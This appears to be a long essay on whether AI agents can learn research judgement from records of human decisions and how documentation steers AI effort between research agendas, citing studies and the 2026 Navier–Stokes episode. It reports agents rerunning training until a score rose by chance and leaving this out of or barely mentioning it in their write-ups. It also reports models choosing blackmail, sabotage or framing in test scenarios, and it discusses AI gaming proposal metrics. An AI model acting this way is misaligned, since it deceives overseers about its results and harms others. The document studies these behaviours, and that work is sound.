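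The reliability of a recorded failure also depends on how similar the new project is to the one where the failure occurred. A record that 100 epochs caused overfitting on one million books may be 99% reliable for a project of the same size, but much less reliable for one with ten million. If the record includes the number of books, an agent can adjust its estimate. Otherwise, the agent has to apply the warning everywhere or guess.

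The date matters most when the agent may have caused the failure. If Sonnet 4.5 couldn't get a complicated method to run, there is good reason to try again with a later model, so the record should also name the model. A measurement that a material breaks down at a certain temperature goes out of date much more slowly, because the material's behavior doesn't depend on the model.

The calculation also changes when many agents read the same record. If 40 agents each decide to spend $500 on a 5% chance worth $1,000, they spend $20,000 in total on that one chance, because they are all testing the same idea. The retry makes sense for one of them, provided that the others can see it is under way and that the agent adds its result to the record.

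## Whether research judgement can be learned from records

Experienced researchers usually decide whether an idea is worth retrying by drawing on what they have seen before, without calculating. This is part of research judgement, or research taste: the ability to choose good problems, read results correctly and know when to change course. It may be the most valuable thing a researcher knows. Recent tests show fairly clearly that AI agents don't have enough of it, but there is much less evidence on whether they can learn it from records of other people's decisions.

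### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from earlier data, for models that make predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

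The agents did the engineering themselves, apart from one software bug that the team had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' opening ideas also resembled the authors' own first approaches. But both authors rejected the papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

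Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and identified five causes of failure.

| Cause | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as good research | Tested ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and settled on a direction too early |
| Little creative problem-solving | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Weak backtracking | Reran experiments but never started again; one rejected six approaches in 14 hours and tried no new one in the 100 or so that remained |
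| Poor use of time and money | Spent less than half the money for model use; one stopped seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper |
| Instruction drift | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore |

Missing information explains little of this. Each agent could ask a second model to review its paper, and in about 15 rounds of revision that reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the faults the human authors found most serious, but these were mixed into a long list with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A supervisor who had seen many papers fail would have told a student which comments mattered most.

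Written instructions didn't solve the problem either. In pilot runs the agents stopped exploring too soon, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second model judged that they had explored enough. The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first, dropped the other two and finished exploring after five hours. This resembles Collins's regress, since somebody following a rule to explore enough still has to judge what is enough.

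The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the pilot logs and rewrite the agents' instructions to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on a single case, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. This was only one attempt, but it is a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes a model can learn better judgement from a record of bad decisions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is close, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it used different software to try the question about tables. It had a different budget problem, using up the $3,000 in just over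 two days with nearly 100 hours left.

### When the agent already knows the method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. Agents had to beat a strong existing baseline by inventing a way to train a language model further. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method slowing down training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

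Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence in their logs of agents inflating scores this way, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

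Two newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, so they didn't need to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also did worse than the original when Epoch gave it the paper.

Fable 5.1 therefore gave up on a method that works. As with the Glasgow physicists' sapphire, knowing how many attempts the original team needed might have kept the agent going. But if it had made a coding mistake that it couldn't find, more attempts wouldn't have helped.

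### Decision histories from code

One possible remedy is to show models many decisions by people with better judgement. The EA Forum post on recording alignment researchers proposed collecting such decisions from screens and meetings. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recovered them from code that researchers had already published.

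Many researchers keep their code in Git, a tool that records each saved change, or commit, with its date. To build the ResearchTrails dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol read each project's commits in order, set aside the 57% that had nothing to do with research choices, and grouped the rest into decisions. It had to quote the relevant code for each decision, and a program discarded quotations that didn't match the original exactly. About 15,000 NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2025 yielded 599 projects with usable histories, containing 13,271 decisions. Roughly half of the decisions concern experiments and 39% concern the method. The others are ablations, which test how much one part or setting of the method matters.

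One project tried to speed up language and image models by merging tokens that carry similar information. Between January and May 2024, the team changed its rule for choosing which tokens to merge several times. It replaced a hard cutoff with a smooth one, went back to plain similarity for a while, and later gave more weight to close neighbours. On 8 May it reversed the way one setting controlled that weighting, then returned to the earlier rule. The history includes no reason for the return. Gong and colleagues had told the annotating model never to invent intentions or results, so the dataset records what each team did and in what order, but includes reasons only where the code makes them plain.

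To test whether these histories are useful, they had Claude Opus 5 distil 19 of them into a skill. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then used the skill to predict the next decision in 134 other projects, given only the first one, two or three decisions in each. A judge model gave each prediction up to 2 points for naming the right part of the project and up to 2 for the right kind of action. The scores below are averaged over the three history lengths.

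| What the predicting model had | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.33 |
| A skill distilled from final papers | 1.33 |
| A skill distilled from the histories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.44 |
| A skill distilled from the histories in their real order | 1.62 |

The histories evidently contain information that the papers leave out, most of it in the order of the decisions. The skill from final papers raised the score from 1.26 to 1.50 when the model had only one earlier decision, but lowered it when the model had two or three. A second judge, Opus 5, also ranked the skill from the real histories first at every length.

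Gong and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 375 examples from 125 projects. Training it to imitate the recorded decisions raised its score from 1.03 to 1.20. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for resembling the real decision, raised it further to 1.51. The same judge gave both the rewards and these scores, but scores from Opus 5 rose by a similar amount, from 1.22 to 1.64.

All of these scores are low. To check the judge, the team had a model write plausible decisions that deliberately differed from the real ones, each taking a related action on a different part of the project. The judge gave these near misses an average score of 2.39. Even with the best skill, the predictions were usually further from what the researchers did than these near misses were.

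### Predicting a choice and choosing well

A model gets full marks for predicting what the researchers did, whether or not it was a good idea. The teams later replaced 12.1% of the decisions in the dataset and abandoned another 11.5%, and a model that imitated them perfectly would repeat all of these. Many were probably worth trying, since nobody knows beforehand which ideas will fail, but the score doesn't distinguish reasonable gambles from mistakes. A model also gets no credit for proposing a better idea than the researchers' own.

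Exact settings don't affect the score either, because Gong and colleagues treat any two increases to the same size setting, such as batch size, as the same strategy. If the ByteDance group's history included the decision to raise the upper limit on ε from 0.2 to 0.28, a prediction that the group would raise it to 0.21 would get 4 out of 4. Yet raising it to 0.21 would change little, since a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.0121 in one update instead of to 0.012.

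The distilled skill shows what a model learns from this kind of target. Under its rules, if a project has data but no way of measuring success, the model should predict that the team will define one. If no rule fits, the model should predict a small extension of the latest decision. The skill also warns against predicting an unrelated new object. These forecasts are sensible because researchers usually do take the next small step. They would be poor advice for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which already made small changes to weak approaches when they needed to start again.

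Some of the patterns that GPT-6 Astra extracted from the histories sound more like judgement. One is to build a small, simple problem that can distinguish between mechanisms that could explain a result. In two worked examples, skills of this kind led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding the faulty component before trying a fix. An agent with that habit might have tested its ideas about tables more carefully before declaring that no signal existed. But two chosen examples don't show how often the advice helps, and nobody ran the experiments that Sol suggested.

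The histories also come only from projects that ended in a paper at a leading conference, so they include no decisions to give up a whole project and no failed projects for a model to compare with the successful ones. Commits, like chat logs, also miss the ideas that researchers rejected early. A model can learn much from such a dataset about how a surviving project develops, but little about which projects to begin.

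### One researcher's taste

People with good judgement still disagree about what is worth doing. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to learn the preferences of individual researchers. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 real requests, on a scale from strong dislike to strong liking. For each researcher, the team trained one model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as a reward to train a second, smaller model to propose ideas.

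Unlike written records, this approach can draw on preferences the researchers couldn't have put into words, because they didn't have to explain their ratings. It therefore suits the kind of knowledge Polanyi described. However, 2,000 ratings would take about 33 hours at one minute per idea.

The models that predicted ratings worked fairly well. For pairs of ideas from new requests, they matched the researcher's ranking 77% of the time for one researcher and 80% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model trained on the other researcher's ratings was right about 75% of the time in both cases, so most of what the models learned was taste that the two researchers share.

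The evidence on the proposed ideas is weaker. The two researchers each judged 30 pairs of ideas, one from their own model and one from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. They preferred their own model's idea in 19 and 17 pairs. If they had chosen at random, there would still have been about a one in 13 chance of their picking their own models in at least 36 of the 60 pairs. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though the researchers' models are very small.

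Liking an idea is also different from being right about it, and Gu and colleagues note that judging the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies. A model trained on predicted taste can also learn to exploit the prediction. Gu and colleagues also used language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of researchers. They trained two versions of Terra's idea generator on a prediction of what Terra likes, but only one had separate checks on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Terra preferred the version with the checks in 69 of 76 pairs.

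### Reasoning that a model wrote afterwards

Decisions and ratings both leave out the reasoning behind them. In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models to write a short passage of reasoning about the goal, constraints and alternatives before each step of a research plan. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored both the reasoning and the steps, and a good step earned a larger bonus when its reasoning was also good.

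The team knew of no dataset of researchers' actual reasoning, so it had GPT-4o write the first examples by composing reasoning to connect the goal, constraints and method of each of nearly 5,000 papers. After the full training, the small models' plans scored an average of 7.85 points higher than plans from the same models with other kinds of prompting or training. Some of those alternatives were weak, and the gain over reinforcement learning that rewarded only the steps was between 3.1 and 5.3 points. Experts preferred the new plans 71% of the time. On plans for AI research, the better of the two small models scored 52.6, about level with a 70-billion-parameter model that had none of this training. The strongest models tested scored higher without the training, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 63.9.

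This is reasonable evidence that a small model plans better when it learns to reason before each step. We can learn little from it about records of human thinking, because GPT-4o already had the authors' method when it wrote the reasoning. That reasoning is probably close to the tidy account that Medawar complained about, in which each thought leads to the step that worked. A researcher's real notes would include reasons that turned out to be wrong, and we can't tell from the study whether those would improve a model's planning or make it worse.

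### Reasons and cases in training on conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that good reasons are worth collecting, though it concerns conduct, not research. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

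What the model learned from reasons also carried over to situations unlike its training. Expanding the set of test-like examples with reasons to 85 million tokens brought the rate down to about 1%. The team got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

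In a simpler experiment, Anthropic trained models on the same examples of cheese preferences but gave them different accounts of the values behind those preferences. The models then showed different preferences in other areas, such as literature and transport. Models can therefore learn different lessons from the same cases, depending on the reasons they have learned to attach to them.

Something similar may hold in research. A model can learn little about how to choose other settings from the bare decision to raise the upper limit on ε. It might recognise the same problem in a different algorithm if it also knew the reason, which was that common tokens could keep gaining probability while rare ones barely moved. But the comparison with conduct is loose. Claude had already learned from its training data what most people consider wrong, and the team had a written standard to check each answer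 against. Nobody has such a standard for research decisions, and the researchers Feldon studied often described their own reasoning inaccurately. If models generalise further from reasons than from individual decisions, they may also generalise further from wrong reasons.

### A more direct test

None of these studies gave an agent records of research decisions and checked whether it did better research. Kirgis and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. One agent would receive a group's earlier papers, and another would receive the same papers along with records of the decisions behind them and the reasons for those decisions. Both would work on the group's next unpublished question, and the group would grade the two resulting papers without knowing which agent wrote which. The records would have to end before the new project began, because later records might contain the answer.

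Grades alone might not show a difference if both papers were as poor as the first two, so the authors could also examine particular decisions, such as whether an agent dropped a weak approach while it still had time to try another, or recognised which criticism was fatal. A reliable result would need many more than two questions. With 20 questions and a budget of $3,000 per agent for each question, model use alone would cost up to $120,000 for the two agents, and the authors would need days to grade each pair of papers properly.

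## How uneven documentation could steer AI effort between research agendas

A test like that gives both agents the same question, but in practice somebody also has to decide which questions agents work on. A research agenda is a line of research with its own questions, methods and idea of progress, and some agendas are much better documented than others. If agents mostly work on what they can find and understand, they may put most of their effort into the best-documented agendas, whether or not those matter most. Alignment researchers have argued about this, but nobody has measured it directly. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI set its models to work on thousands of open problems in the autumn of 2026.

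### Unfinished agendas as instructions

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that research that would take people decades is still worth starting, even if AI takes over most research within a few years, as some alignment researchers expect. His reason is that people will give capable AI researchers the directions that somebody has already made legible, so any research done now changes which directions are available. People can use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to direct an AI's work. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

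Nesov had in mind theoretical fields such as agent foundations, which studies in general terms what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Before the handover, these fields only have to become clear enough for someone to write a good prompt, even if they haven't produced anything useful. A theorist might leave behind a definition that almost works, three cases where it gives the wrong answer, and a guess about the cause. An AI could start from that, whereas the prompt "solve alignment" would leave it to choose both the problem and the method. The Effective Altruism Forum post on recording alignment researchers rested on a related hope, that data on alignment work would help alignment more than it would help capabilities research.

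The argument fits badly with research meant to change events during the handover. In an earlier exchange, a reader told Nesov that such research has to be nearly ready beforehand. If a group wants companies to adopt a safer way of building AI, an almost finished design that already has supporters is worth much more than a few ideas that an AI could develop later. Nesov replied that even a finished idea would be a long way from the theory and software needed to replace today's models, so on a two-year timeline its supporters would need AI's help anyway. That seems right about the engineering, but an AI can't quickly win support for a design.

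One reader of Nesov's post guessed that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from testing current systems or working on policy. The reader also warned that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI's work, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing their work. That motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument applies to any research, so people can use it to justify whatever they already favour, and it doesn't help them choose between agendas.

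It is stronger for records that nobody could produce quickly later. Another reader gave the example of ageing, where researchers spend decades collecting data on slow processes. An AI could analyse the data faster than people can, but it couldn't go back and take the measurements.

Readers also disagreed about who will direct AI researchers. If company leaders decide what their AI researchers do, an agenda the leaders don't respect may get no AI effort, however good its notes are. One reader replied that several companies compete to sell their best models, so outsiders can use them on their own agendas. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power, and perhaps their best models, for themselves.

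Events since then partly support each side. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In October it released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing for each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Many research groups could afford that, if companies sell them a model that is good enough.

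### Work that experiments or proofs can check

An AI can learn what to try from a good record, but people also need to know whether the result is any good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks their ability to judge this will largely determine which alignment research AI can safely take over first.

He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest kind, they only have to watch whether a number improves, as when a model gets better at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but further experiments or mathematical proofs can show that an interpretation was wrong. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs don't help much, and people can only think about the question and argue. Philosophy is one of his main examples. Some alignment work is also conceptual, including overall strategies for making AI safe and early proposals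 for supervising systems that didn't exist yet.

Hard thinking alone doesn't make research conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith excludes relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

His plan is to automate the checkable part of alignment research first, then use it to make AI's work on the rest easier to trust. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging AI work, such as splitting a hard question into parts that people can check. They could also study how well a model's behaviour carries over to harder cases. For example, if people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get some idea of whether to trust it on level 3. With enough methods like this, people might come to rely on AI for conceptual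 questions too.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI can reach the level of top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances first, though he expects safe superintelligence to require more such advances. He also lists a shortage of data as a possible obstacle, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

One reader objected that a model in the physics test might learn to write answers that look right to people. Such answers may also be right at levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 nobody could tell whether they were.

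The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that normal science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Somebody who trusted only experiments would repeat both, get the same two numbers, and decide that the answer depends on the method. Wentworth thinks one of the measurements rested on a false assumption that the researchers hadn't noticed, and that repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal it.

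Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested the explanation, people could probably test it. For instance, the chemical might clear the gap between two cells before anything reabsorbs it. Wentworth objected that people can usually check a missing idea that a model points out, but can't check its report that nothing is missing. He had already shown models ideas containing a serious confusion, and they had failed to mention it. Carlsmith answered that other sciences have the same difficulty, so companies will have a commercial reason to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed, but thought the solution might require very different methods, which would bring their own surprises.

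Another reader suspected that research on making AI more capable is easier to automate, because developers can ultimately judge it by revenue, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith thought this very possible.

The evidence so far fits Carlsmith's ordering. AI has done very well in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, and badly on Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended questions. But this evidence doesn't test his plan, and nobody has shown that automating the experiments makes AI's conceptual work more trustworthy. A theoretical agenda could therefore have excellent notes and still gain little from agents, because its researchers couldn't tell which of 100 proposed answers was right.

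### Choosing and preparing work to hand over

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) recommended that safety researchers start preparing before AI can do research by itself. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, but he was giving a personal view. He thinks an instruction to solve alignment is far too vague, and that people who haven't already thought hard about how to judge a plan may not recognise a good one.

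He wants researchers to write up well-scoped projects and decide in advance how to measure success. The measures have to be hard to game, because people may have little time to sort through thousands of proposals, and an AI might try to score well without making real progress. He thinks researchers in fields where automation should help most could reasonably spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out.

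Writing proposals for agents to try suits work that divides into independent pieces. A group could write 50 proposals for improving a monitor (a model that checks another model for bad behaviour), and agents could try them all at once. It suits sequential work less well, because writing each proposal properly depends on knowing the result of the one before.

Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He calls this being "bitter-lessoned", after the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods designed by hand. He still thinks the work is worth doing if it gives safety research a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

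Researchers also have to decide which agendas to prepare. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, proposes five questions to ask about each one:

| Question about an agenda | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can weak work look like progress? | Agents could produce a great deal of it before anyone noticed | An interpretability method explains 40–60% of a behaviour, but safety may depend on what remains after 99% |
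| Can agents work on many parts at once? | Extra agents help less if they have to wait for each other | Experiments on model behaviour can run side by side, but theories of intelligence often have one central obstacle |
| Does it contain short tasks? | AI can take over tasks of a few hours before tasks of several weeks | Many people can build test environments in parallel, but each environment still takes a long time |
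| How directly does it lead to safe superintelligence? | The same speed-up achieves more on a direct route | Finding the parts of a model that hold its goals may be quicker than making the whole model robust |
| Will AI companies see the point? | They will probably direct most of the AI labour | Few companies would devote their agents to infra-Bayesianism, a highly abstract theory, even if it were the best approach |

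These are one writer's judgements, with no data on how well they predict anything. They suggest that a researcher can use better documentation to describe an agenda's short tasks and explain to companies why it matters, but that documentation won't let agents do two steps at once if the second depends on the result of the first.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, uses "legible" in a different sense, to describe a safety problem that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand. They are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while such a problem remains unsolved. Solving it removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner and researchers have less time for the problems that leaders don't see. Dai concludes that work on legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an obscure problem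 legible is almost as good as solving it.

A problem can be clear to leaders but not to agents, or the other way round. Every executive may know that chatbots invent facts, but this doesn't give an agent anything to work on. Researchers could also write 50 precise tasks for agents on a problem that no executive has heard of. A better research record therefore doesn't necessarily achieve what Dai wants. If it helps agents solve a problem that leaders already worry about, it might even lead to an earlier release.

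Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for problems to be solved before releasing AI. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release AI regardless of unsolved problems, solving one doesn't bring the release forward, and most of the harm Dai describes disappears. Dai also gave a counter-argument, drawn from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on a visible problem in today's models may teach people what they need to know to solve a less visible one later.

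Another reader distrusted any argument for not doing something good because others might respond badly. The reply was that people who build more powerful AI defend themselves in much the same way, by trusting others to make it safe. None of this settles how leaders behave when researchers solve a problem, and one contract is weak evidence either way.

### Twenty extra tasks

An invented example shows how documentation could move effort between agendas. A company has 1,000 agent-weeks to spend, where an agent-week is one agent working for a week. Three agendas have 60, 30 and 10 well-specified tasks, and the company divides the time equally among the tasks. Researchers on the third agenda then write 20 more well-specified tasks.

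| | First agenda | Second agenda | Third agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at first | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent-weeks at first | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Tasks after the addition | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent-weeks after the addition | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Before the addition, the third agenda had 10 of the 100 tasks and so got a tenth of the time. Now it has 30 of 120 and gets a quarter. The 20 new tasks have moved 100 agent-weeks from the first agenda and 50 from the second, although the importance of each agenda hasn't changed. If each task took a day to write up, 20 days of writing would have redirected almost three years of agent work.

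Researchers on the other two agendas could add tasks too. If the first agenda's list also grows by 20 tasks, the third agenda gets about 214 agent-weeks instead of 250. If all three original lists had doubled, the split would have stayed at 600, 300 and 100.

Effort often won't follow the number of tasks, though. Company leaders might fix a budget for each agenda, so the third would still get 100 agent-weeks, spread over 30 tasks. If each of the 20 new tasks depends on the one before, agents can start only the first. Splitting effort equally among the tasks that are ready to start would then give the third agenda about 109 agent-weeks. Researchers could also cut 10 tasks into 30 without adding any information, and a sensible company would stop allocating effort by task count once it noticed. If agents can find good tasks for themselves, the length of a human-written list may hardly matter.

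The example also assumes that the agents never run out of useful work. Suppose instead that no task can use more than 5 agent-weeks. The original 100 tasks then use only 500 of the 1,000 available agent-weeks, including 50 for the third agenda. Adding 20 tasks to that agenda raises its total to 150 and takes nothing from the others. Documentation draws effort away from other agendas only when agents' time is scarce. If good tasks are scarcer, as they may be once agents can carry out projects cheaply, the extra tasks use time that would otherwise be idle.

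### What OpenAI's agents worked on

There seem to be no published figures on how AI effort divides among alignment agendas, but OpenAI has given some for mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down under a smooth outside force.

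OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave its agents all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It assigned versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. It also gave the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After about 100 agents solved the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, staff decided Navier–Stokes looked most promising and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

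The agents wrote about 130 billion of their 300 billion tokens (43%) on Navier–Stokes, one of more than half a dozen problems. All the Millennium problems have careful official descriptions, so differences in documentation can't explain that split. Staff allocated effort based on signs of progress, which an equal division among tasks would ignore.

Documentation probably mattered more for getting a problem onto OpenAI's list. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. By the company's count, 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. A problem that exists only in a mathematician's head can't be on such a list. But this doesn't show that well-described problems got more effort than badly described ones, or that any field lost effort because its problems weren't written down.

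Work on the Navier–Stokes problem is also a good real example of people and AI continuing an unfinished human agenda. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a second AI-aided team both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing flows that break down under an outside force. Their forces were rough, and the prize problem needs a smooth one. The example supports Nesov only up to a point, because their programme had produced proven theorems and so was far more advanced than the hopelessly incomplete agendas he wants to defend.

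### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

A clear record also makes it easier for somebody else's agents to finish the work. A researcher who mainly wants the problem solved may be glad of this, but one whose career depends on solving it first may prefer to keep quiet. By both sides' accounts of the Navier–Stokes episode, very little information was enough to attract a rival.

The second team was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme for most of a year as a personal project, using several models, and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and they finished checking the proof by computer on 22 August. They delayed publication because the proof was barely readable and they wanted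 to rewrite it.

According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they launched their agents. The agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes about 88 hours later. OpenAI says it then contacted the pair, believing they had solved the same problem, and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It learned only then that their result was about Euler.

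Buckmaster published his own account on the night of 7 September. He wrote that OpenAI first claimed very little human input, but that it emerged during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches. He was alarmed that the proof used an outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. According to Scientific American, he claims that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him the model had no access to his prompts, but that Bubeck wouldn't say whether user data had been used to train it. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

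Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work, and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI's Euler result, for example, involves no outside force.

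The company first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. It later said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The statements could both be true, because the later one covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

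An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the pair's data made any difference. But OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and the rumour was wrong about what the pair had solved. The pair had published nothing and kept their proof private, but they still faced competition. OpenAI didn't need a good record of their work to know where to send its agents, because Clay had published the problem 26 years earlier.

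### Reasons to leave an agenda unwritten

Terence Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that in many areas AI had made problems of very different difficulty equally easy to solve, so that promising problems were now the scarce resource. If even a rumour can set off a massive AI effort before a project reaches its full potential, researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions, which Tao warned "would reverse centuries of traditions of open science". Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". In the declaration, which Tao republished in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they object to companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark.

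Tao said that the October release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects because mathematicians working on overlapping problems had received no warning (EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026)). Students and postdocs use moderately hard problems to build expertise and show what they can do. If they fear that an AI will solve a problem first, they may keep their questions to themselves.

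Researchers may also hesitate to show their work to the AI tools they use. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Buckmaster (2026) accuses AI companies of mining their customers' unpublished work, private notes and grant applications while competing with them. Researchers have to trust a company before they will type an unfinished idea into its tools, whether or not it misuses such material. Ideas they hold back won't reach tools like the Live Research Manager.

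Companies also leave gaps in the documentation. Tao complains that they refuse to disclose their negative results, so nobody can see where problems become hard for AI. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI supplied its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. A student choosing a thesis topic would learn a lot from a list of the roughly 3,600 problems that didn't lead to a published result, especially if it included what the model had tried.

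Tao reports that projects have already been disrupted, but his fear about secrecy is still a prediction. Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians now share fewer problems. If they do, the decline will probably be uneven, because a student with one good problem risks more by publishing it than a professor with twenty. The problems available to AI agents would then reflect established researchers' agendas more than newcomers'.

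## How to write a research record for a model

A researcher writing a record, whether to publish it or to keep it within a group, has to choose what to include, and the evidence supports some choices much better than others.

| Advice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Leave out what the model knows or can easily find | Experiments with context files and skills |
| Write down exact settings and how to score the result | Experiments in which agents reproduced papers |
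| Note how much each setting matters | Judgement |
| Give the reasons for decisions and the rejected options | Judgement, with indirect support from Kutasov and colleagues' training on conduct |
| Record failures with their conditions and a link to the logs | Experiments, mostly small or outside research |
| Ask about particular past decisions | Interviews with surgeons; judgement where a model asks the questions |
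| Try the record on a fresh agent and repair it | Judgement and software companies' practice |

### One sentence in a paper

An invented project illustrates this advice. A group wants to know when a chat model, M8, gives a false answer. M8 processes text in 32 stages, or layers. Each time M8 answers, the group's software copies a few thousand numbers from one layer. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the answer false if the total is high enough.

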